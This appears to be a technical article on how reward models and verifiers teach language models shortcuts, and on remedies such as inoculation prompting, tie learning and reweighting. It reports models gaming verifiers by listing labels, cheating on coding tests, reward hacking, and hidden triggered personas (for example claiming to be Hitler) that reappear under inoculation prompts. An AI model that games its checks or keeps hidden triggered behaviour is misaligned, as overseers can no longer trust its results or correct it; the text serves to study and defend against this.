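Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 words. A user asks for the capital of Australia. The one-word answer "Canberra" gets about 2 points, and a 300-word essay that names Sydney gets 3.

The starting model gives a short correct answer 90% of the time and a long wrong answer 10% of the time. In GRPO, a group of eight responses might contain seven short answers and one long one, for an average reward of 2.125. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the long answer's advantage is +0.875 and each short answer's is −0.125, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

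The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of the essay rise by a factor of e^(1/β).

| Price of moving, β | Probability of the padded wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

A 300-word essay that names Canberra would get 5 points. If the starting model wrote such an essay even 1% of the time, training with β = 0.2 would strongly favor it. A reward for length therefore makes answers less accurate only when the model can't write a long answer that is also correct. Otherwise, the answers just take longer to read than necessary.

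Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general version of this calculation. If p is the starting probability of an unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, then the best policy changes that probability by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the starting model's responses with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all its responses. In the example at β = 1, this comes to 13 percentage points, the same as in the table.

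Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, unless the difference in reward is large or β is small. The averages of e^(r/β) also depend heavily on the highest rewards. Training can therefore make the policy more sycophantic even when the reward model gives sycophantic answers lower scores on average, if a few of those answers score extremely well and the KL penalty is weak. The average score for agreement is not enough to predict whether training will increase sycophancy.

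### Length bias in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RL came from longer responses. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD).

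| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before / after RL (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 / 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 / 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 / 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from grouping responses by length and comparing rewards before and after RL within each group. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose among responses of similar length. The share in the last column was higher on Stack, probably in part because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

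People preferred the longer WebGPT response only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward model learned individual pairs. For most pairs, it gave the two responses nearly equal scores throughout training. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, people had preferred the longer response, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response. So a small set of easy pairs seems to have strongly influenced the scores, much as gradient starvation would predict.

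They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. Any bias the judges have towards long answers can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those responses were longer than the trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to learn to write more descriptive text.

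### Biases in recent reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and several have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models at or near the top of a standard benchmark and an older one based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. For each school maths problem in a set, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and with a padded version of that correct answer (477 words).

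| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

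The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. The same padding made the four newer models more likely to choose the wrong answer, and it lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' behavior to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

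On a broader benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, the newer models' scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so these models may not penalise length everywhere. But longer answers may simply be better on many of those prompts. The maths test isolates the effect of padding better because it holds the final answer fixed, although a small language model wrote the padding and may have made some of the explanations worse.

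The fourth column of the table shows a bias against uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and compared this with a wrong answer stated plainly. On multiple-choice maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark at the time, preferred the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model would often get a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually preferred the confident one, although the AllenAI model did not on one of the four datasets.

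The sycophancy test used only questions that each reward model got right by itself, and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The models should never have favoured a wrong suggestion, but they did so 24% to 63% of the time. The AllenAI model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time, so the suggestion clearly influenced it. The DeBERTa model agreed with correct suggestions 60% of the time and with wrong ones 63% of the time, so whether the user was right made almost no difference.

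Fein and colleagues also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. One favours options in particular positions in a list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the others tended to favour the first over the last. The size of the effect varied a lot by subject. When the options appeared in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by 24 points on maths problems depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by only 2 points on general-knowledge questions.

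The other new bias concerns the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses written by 24 models, the researchers measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, which indicates how much it reads like that model's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa. This is the least certain of the five biases because the test doesn't hold quality fixed, and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B might also be better.

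None of these tests trained a policy, so they show which behaviours the reward models would favour, but not how far a policy would adopt them. The biases also interact. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising length made a policy's answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A verifier doesn't depend on raters' tastes, but it can only reward what it checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. The model gets a description of each train's cars and a label, eastbound or westbound, and must give a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be correct, so a common way to check an answer is to apply the rule to the trains in the puzzle and see whether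 it gives the right labels.

A model can pass this check by labeling each train individually ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound") instead of finding a rule. In some answers this was harder to see. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition was that the train contains one of several specific cars, listed by name.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and change nothing else. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels after train 0 becomes t1, but a list that mentions train 0 no longer applies. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the check on the original puzzle and fails it on the renamed one. The test requires only the model's answer, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret. It is a kind of counterfactual pair, except that they edit the verifier's copy of the puzzle and the model answers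 only once.

They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the models they classify as trained by RL with a verifier.

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
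| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The eight models classified as trained without a verifier, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The other models produced 500, of which 459 were on medium and hard puzzles. GPT-5 Nano accounts for 368 of the shortcuts. On the hard puzzles, it would pass the ordinary check about 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-5. But it actually solved only 3% of them, fewer than GPT-5, so ranking the two models by that check would put them in the wrong order.

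The number of shortcuts GPT-5 Mini took rose from 0 to 32 to 83 as its reasoning effort increased. The model was the same throughout, so the extra reasoning probably caused the increase. But the extra reasoning also raised the share of hard puzzles that the model really solved from 8% to 44%, so most of the extra successes at that level were real.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence about training. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, so their classification is an assumption, and the two groups also differ in ability and in how long they reason. Two of the RL-trained OLMo models took no shortcuts. The most informative pair is OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training except that the second had more RL. The first took no shortcuts and the second took 13 in 1,000, which suggests that longer RL contributed, although the effect is small.

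Helff and colleagues therefore tested this directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The first copy was rewarded using the ordinary check, and the second using the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

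### When weak tests accept wrong programs

Coding tasks have a similar problem, because a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out over many attempts, as random noise in the reward tends to do.

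Zhang trained small coding models with GRPO on 250 Python tasks from the standard MBPP dataset. One copy of each model received rewards based on the original tests, about three per task. The other received rewards based on a different set, with about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The main experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per test set, and Zhang repeated it with two other models of similar size.

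After 400 steps, the Qwen model trained on the stronger tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than the one trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both models had improved by about 2 points over the starting model, so neither training run had failed. The weak tests made progress look better than it was, because they gave 8.37 points more reward during training.

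About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the weak tests failed the stronger ones, and this share hardly changed during training. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that failed and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the stronger tests or differences in convention. So the weak tests rewarded real mistakes, but the model didn't learn to make more of them. In a further preregistered experiment, Zhang trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

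Zhang then sampled programs from the untrained models to see whether they already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 tasks where wrong programs kept earning rewards, the wrong programs that passed the weak tests before training produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those written during training. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model also predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made. The comparison with untrained models was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered results.

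The average could also hide worse performance on particular tasks. On held-out tasks that also had weak tests, the Qwen model trained on the weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other copy. But one of the other models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction, so this may be chance.

### Did training create the shortcut or select it?

Both studies changed only the source of the reward, so they can show what that change caused. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, it caused the growing gap between the two checks, although the usual size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one run per verifier. In Zhang's experiment, it made little difference to the average ability of small models over a few hundred steps, but that result may not hold for larger models or much longer training.

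Neither comparison shows where the shortcut came from, because that requires sampling the starting model, as Zhang did. Helff and colleagues don't report how often their model listed the trains before training. OLMo-3 7B, a close relative, never did so in 1,000 puzzles, but a model that lists them once in 1,000 attempts on average would still have a 37% chance of never doing so in that many puzzles. RL makes so many attempts that it could find and strengthen a response that rare. A shortcut can therefore occur in the starting model and still become common only because of RL. The two studies don't contradict each other about the shortcut's origin, but they differ on whether it becomes more common during training.

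Li and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because listing the trains works on every puzzle, while each weak test in MBPP accepts a different mistake. Their only evidence for this is the multiplication experiment with a tiny network.

How often the model produces correct answers may also matter. When a group of responses contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same reward, so the update does not directly favour the wrong one. In Zhang's experiment, only 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program had no correct one. On hard train puzzles, a model that rarely finds the rule would get nearly all its reward from lists, so the updates would mostly strengthen listing. This would also explain why the shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' tests were concentrated in the harder puzzles.

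## What prevents a model from learning the shortcut?

Remedies for shortcut learning differ mainly in what they require. Some need training examples in which the correlation breaks. Others work without such examples but need someone to identify the spurious feature. A few need neither, but they provide the least information for distinguishing the shortcut from the intended feature when the two are perfectly correlated in the data.

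### Adding counterexamples

The most direct way to prevent a shortcut is to add prompts that contradict it, such as "3/10 review: ..." in the film task. The share of such prompts that GPT-2 needed ranged from 1% to 50%, depending on the features. The added prompts have to contradict the particular shortcut, which even a large amount of good data may not do.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. Training on harmful examples like these can cause *emergent misalignment*, where a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck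 in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the question was about being bored on a fishing trip. The other 80% of the recipes were harmless, but none of them was for fish, so they did not break the link between fish and harm.

Mixing in unrelated good data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

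Relevant counterexamples can also teach a model a new shortcut if they are unbalanced. BERT, for instance, learned from selected HANS examples that a passive premise means "not entailed".

### Making a few counterexamples count for more

If the data contain some counterexamples but too few, the trainer can give them more influence. Researchers developed three methods for this between 2019 and 2022, mainly on classifiers.

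The first is *worst-group training*, or group distributionally robust optimization, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g,

where θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ(x) for its prediction and ℓ for the loss. The groups combine a label with the presence or absence of the spurious feature, so someone has to label both.

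In the linear classifier from the discussion of gradient starvation, ordinary training at p = 0.05 pushed the weight on the word "review" up to about 2.9 while the weight on the rating was still zero. Under the worst-group objective, any positive weight on the word increases the loss of the spurious-only group, and any negative weight increases the loss of the other two groups. The best weight on the word is therefore zero, and the only way to reduce the loss further is to use the rating.

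This advantage disappears if the network can memorise. The software library *DeconDTN-Toolkit* summarises Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large networks reach zero training error and still fail on the worst group in testing. Once a network has memorised every counterexample, every group's loss is near zero, so the maximum loss over groups does not show which rule the network uses. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the fix is strong regularisation, especially a penalty on large weights, and early stopping. With these and correct group labels, worst-group training has substantially improved accuracy on the worst group in new data.

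Worst-group training also can't protect a group that is missing from the training data, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that a perfect correlation removes whole groups. In the film task, worst-group training therefore doesn't discourage the model from writing praise only when both features are present.

Another difficulty arises when the model can't detect the target feature at all, as when GPT-2 can't tell whether the number of spaces is even. If the trainer maximises the lowest average reward of any group, the best policy is to write praise after half of the prompts that start with a hyphen, which earns 0.5 on both kinds of hyphen prompt. At p = 0.05, this lowers the overall average reward from 0.95 to about 0.74, and the model still can't detect the target feature.

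*RobustDebias* (2026) applies the method to language models to reduce social bias, with groups defined by whether a sentence mentions attributes such as gender or religion. These groups are easier to label than groups defined by an unexpected cue in a prompt.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) removes the need for group labels in the training data. The trainer briefly trains one model, then trains a second, counting each example the first model got wrong several times. In the film task at p = 0.05, a first model that follows the word "review" fails on the 1,229 spurious-only prompts. If each of these counts ten times, they make up about 34% of the second model's training data instead of 5%.

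The method depends on the first model misclassifying the counterexamples. At p = 0, following the shortcut produces no mistakes, so there is nothing to upweight. A first model that trains for too long may memorise the counterexamples, and then they no longer appear on the list of mistakes. The list also includes examples with wrong labels, so the second model will learn more from those too.

The third method, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), assumes that a network may have learned the target feature but given it too little weight. The trainer freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label. This takes little compute, and it fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, where some neurons learned the real rule while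 others kept the shortcut. It can't help if no neuron represents the target feature after the original training.

Last-layer retraining suits a reward model better than a policy. A reward model usually ends in a single linear layer that turns the network's representation into a score. When the policy is a language model, its last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, so it has no single weight on "high rating" to correct.

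### Telling the model the false rule

All these methods need some counterexamples, but *inoculation prompting* can work without any if the trainer can describe the shortcut. The trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts, either asking for the unwanted behaviour or stating the false rule, and leaves the responses unchanged. The instruction is left out at test time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on restaurant reviews. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had to reply with a sentiment score from 0 to 4. The researchers filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. They reversed the correlation in the test set, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

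Inoculation meant adding a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Over at least ten training runs, the best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst did much better than adding a corrective instruction only at test time, which made little difference.

Describing the correlation worked better than ordering the model to give ambiance reviews a higher score, and naming ambiance as a category in the list worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". Spelling out the exact scores was slightly worse. Control sentences that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse than the sentences about ambiance. In a further experiment, the researchers planted a correlation with food and removed the list of topics, which made the shortcut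 less obvious. Inoculation again beat all the alternatives they tried.

The correlation in the training data was perfect, so worst-group training and upweighting would have had no counterexamples to use. But the shortcut solved only part of the task. A mention of ambiance narrowed the score to 3 or 4, and the model still had to read the review to choose between them. The target feature therefore kept some training signal throughout, unlike the rating in the film task at p = 0.

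### Why does it work?

Wichers and colleagues propose that inoculation works by making it unnecessary to learn the unwanted behaviour. If the prompt alone makes the model rate ambiance reviews higher, the model's answers fit the training labels better from the start, so training changes the model less. In terms of gradient starvation, the sentence in the prompt increases the margin, which weakens the error signal for the shortcut.

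They put this into a formula. Let T be how strongly the model shows a behaviour. Training with the inoculation prompt then changes T, measured without the prompt, by

k · (T* − T_prompt),

where T* is the level in the training labels, T_prompt is the level that the prompt produces in the untrained model, and k is how much of the change carries over when the prompt is gone. Suppose T starts at 5 without the prompt, the labels correspond to 80, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises T by 75. If the inoculation prompt already brings the untrained model to 60, training adds only 20, and the model ends at 25 instead of 80.

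The formula predicts that prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training will inoculate better. In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation before fine-tuning, as the model's accuracy on data that fit the correlation minus its accuracy on data that reversed it. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculated training. A trainer can therefore compare candidate prompts before fine-tuning. The 0.90 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the prompts compared included neutral and irrelevant ones, and separating those from the relevant ones is easier than ranking the relevant ones.

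The corresponding correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings, where models learned to cheat on coding tests, agree with users' wrong answers, or write toxic replies. Small wording changes could also matter for no obvious reason. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

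Inoculation prompts helped in one case where, by the formula, they shouldn't have. None of the four prompts made a Qwen 2 model cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, probably because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Yet after fine-tuning entirely on cheating solutions, models trained with two of the prompts solved more problems correctly than the original model. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so adding just any text wasn't enough. Perhaps the model learned what the inoculation prompt meant early enough in fine-tuning to link the cheating to the prompt instead of learning to cheat in general.

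Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the trainer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, and inoculating against brevity barely reduced playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because prompting for playfulness also makes responses more empathetic. A similar problem seems likely for spurious features that are relevant to the right answer, such as negation in natural language inference.

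### Does the shortcut go away or hide?

Every inoculated model is tested on a different kind of prompt than it was trained on, and this alone could explain some of the benefit. A model can tie what it learns to any fixed text that appears in all its training prompts, so removing that text weakens whatever the model learned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to this. The shoe-size control in the restaurant experiment is good evidence that the change of prompt doesn't explain the whole benefit, since the shoe-size sentence was also removed at test time. The change may still contribute.

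The model may also keep the shortcut and use it whenever a prompt resembles the training prompt. The restaurant experiment provides some evidence of this. When the test prompt stated the false rule about ambiance, the inoculated model was less accurate than a model trained without inoculation, so it relied on ambiance more.

In other settings, the trigger didn't have to match the training prompt so closely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. They also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this suppressed the persona when the prompt was absent. With the prompt present, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost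 every time, and they often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona came back only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

These experiments are about personas and broad misbehaviour, where a hidden trigger is dangerous because a user might type it by accident or on purpose. The risk is smaller for a sentiment classifier if the developer writes all the instructions. But a developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts will miss any remaining behaviour that appears only with the trigger.

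Africa and Holmes try to make the trigger impossible to type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then fine-tune the model with the token as the whole inoculation prompt, and delete the token before release. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt, the model inoculated in ordinary language gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model inoculated with the token.

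The token did not work for every trait. When Qwen learned to confirm users' answers to maths problems, it confirmed wrong ones 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with an English prompt and 27.4% with the token. Africa and Holmes also conclude that the method hides the trait rather than deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could search for strings that restored much of the trait in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, though not in Qwen.

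### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The restaurant experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but in RL an instruction that permits a shortcut can also make the model use it more often, which gives training more chances to strengthen it. One way to avoid this is to generate responses with a prompt that discourages the shortcut, then train the model on those responses with a prompt that permits it.

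Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. Some models were inoculated, meaning that their training prompt described cheating as acceptable. Models learned to cheat with or without inoculation. Those trained without it also became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone or framing a colleague, while the inoculated models scored about the same on tests of this wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

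*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether models kept cheating after the inoculation prompt was removed. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt with the prompt and almost never without it. The difference is clear, but one would also expect it if the models had tied cheating to the wording of the training prompt.

Other results with RL are less favourable. Jose and Stastny report that an external replication on different models found no measurable benefit. Africa and Holmes describe the protection against reward hacking in another study as only partial. Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. All this work concerns cheating on a reward, and none of it adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, so the restaurant result still has no counterpart in RL.

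Changing what a model says about a behaviour does not replace the prompt. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the same RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

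### Making a reward model ignore a named feature

When the reward favours the shortcut, a developer who can specify the unwanted behaviour can sometimes add a penalty for it, as was done for unnecessary tool calls. When a learned reward model scores the shortcut higher, the developer has to change how that model is trained.

PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, starts from the principle that a score shouldn't change when a response becomes longer or more flattering and nothing else changes. It measures each named feature in every response. A program counts length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair of responses becomes

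−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar values on the named features and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting K strengthens the training signal from the matched pairs, where the named features can't explain the preference. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch, so it penalises any overall tendency to score longer or more flattering answers higher.

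The second term probably has the larger effect, because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, which raises the error signal for a pair with equal scores from 0.5 to at most 0.525. But penalising every correlation with a feature assumes that the feature is irrelevant, and the features they list for GPT-4o to rate include helpfulness, which a reward model should favour.

PRISM scored 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best earlier method. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But in RM-Bench's hard section, where the wrong response has the more impressive style, PRISM chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, which is below chance and below several existing reward models. A reward can therefore be uncorrelated with the named features overall and still depend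 on style when style and correctness conflict, perhaps through formatting or other unnamed features. Removing one bias can also strengthen another.

A different approach is to reduce the influence of training pairs that seem to teach the shortcut. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the preferred response in each pair to remove surface properties such as formatting or wordiness while keeping its content. During training, they check how much the edits change the reward model's margin between the preferred and the rejected response. Each pair then gets the weight

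w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. For example, if the preferred response leads by 1.2 points and the edited version leads by 0.5, s is 0.7 and the pair counts for 0.3.

| Reward model | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench hard section |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, weights fixed before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
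| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 71.0% | 46.9% |

The second row shows why the weights have to follow the model as it learns. Before training, the reward model has no shortcut yet, so its reactions to the edits don't reveal which pairs will teach one. Weights computed at that point made the result worse than no reweighting. The gain on the hard section was large for the 4B model, but it only brought the model up to the level of guessing. (PRISM used different training data, so its row isn't a direct comparison.)

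Reweighting also needs some pairs that the shortcut doesn't explain. If every preferred response were better formatted and the model relied on formatting in all of them, every pair would get the same low weight, and their relative influence wouldn't change.

### Training on ties

Instead of discounting misleading comparisons, a trainer can add comparisons that should have no winner. A *tie* is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ in the spurious feature, such as the same answer with and without emojis. Each version counts as the winner half the time. If m is the model's margin between the two, the average loss is

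−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0, when the model is indifferent to the feature.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) explains why more ordinary comparisons wouldn't have the same effect as ties. A spurious feature can predict the winner directly, or it can accompany a good quality and get some of the credit for it. Both correlations come from the data source, so collecting more data from that source changes neither. Ties remove both correlations because the two versions have equal good qualities and neither wins more often.

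A tie pushes the model in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's margin on that tie. This is zero if the model is indifferent, 0.24 for a margin of 0.5, and 0.91 for a margin of 3. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary comparisons, measure its margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins. They then train a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that no other selection based only on margins reduces reliance on the spurious features more, at least when the ties have a small total weight.

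They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, trained with DPO, in two tasks where the spurious correlation reversed at test time. In one, the model recommended one of two hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term for each hotel. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, were spurious. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always right, and in the training data it usually contained more emojis.

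| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On the emoji task, even with 500 selected ties, the model still chose the wrong response almost a third of the time, so the method reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

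Ties are easier to make than counterexamples because nobody has to find a bad response that has the spurious feature. But the trainer must be able to change the feature without changing the response's quality. Deleting emojis is safe, but shortening an answer may remove useful information, in which case the pair is no longer a tie. Moya and colleagues assume that a supply of valid ties already exists.

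### Can a method work without knowing the feature?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate relevant from irrelevant features without a list of either. Their method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. The original representation must still be reconstructable from the two parts together, so the second part can store information that the reward doesn't need.

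To test CausalRM, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both. Compared with training on unaltered data, training on the altered data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. An earlier method that limits information but, unlike CausalRM, doesn't split the representation lost 4.0 points.

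This is a large improvement for a method that was given no description of the phrase, but the data contained evidence against relying on it. If the phrase was added independently to each response, it appeared in only the rejected response in 4% of the pairs, and in both or neither in another 32%. With a perfect correlation, nothing in the method's objective would mark the phrase as irrelevant. The phrase would predict every preference and take very little information to encode, so it could enter the part of the representation that determines the reward.

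## How can one check that a shortcut is gone?

Accuracy on held-out data can't show that a remedy has worked, because data from the same source usually contain the same correlation. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the right answer on 95% of the test inputs. The table compares a model that follows only the spurious feature with one that uses the target feature but makes some mistakes. (The numbers are invented.)

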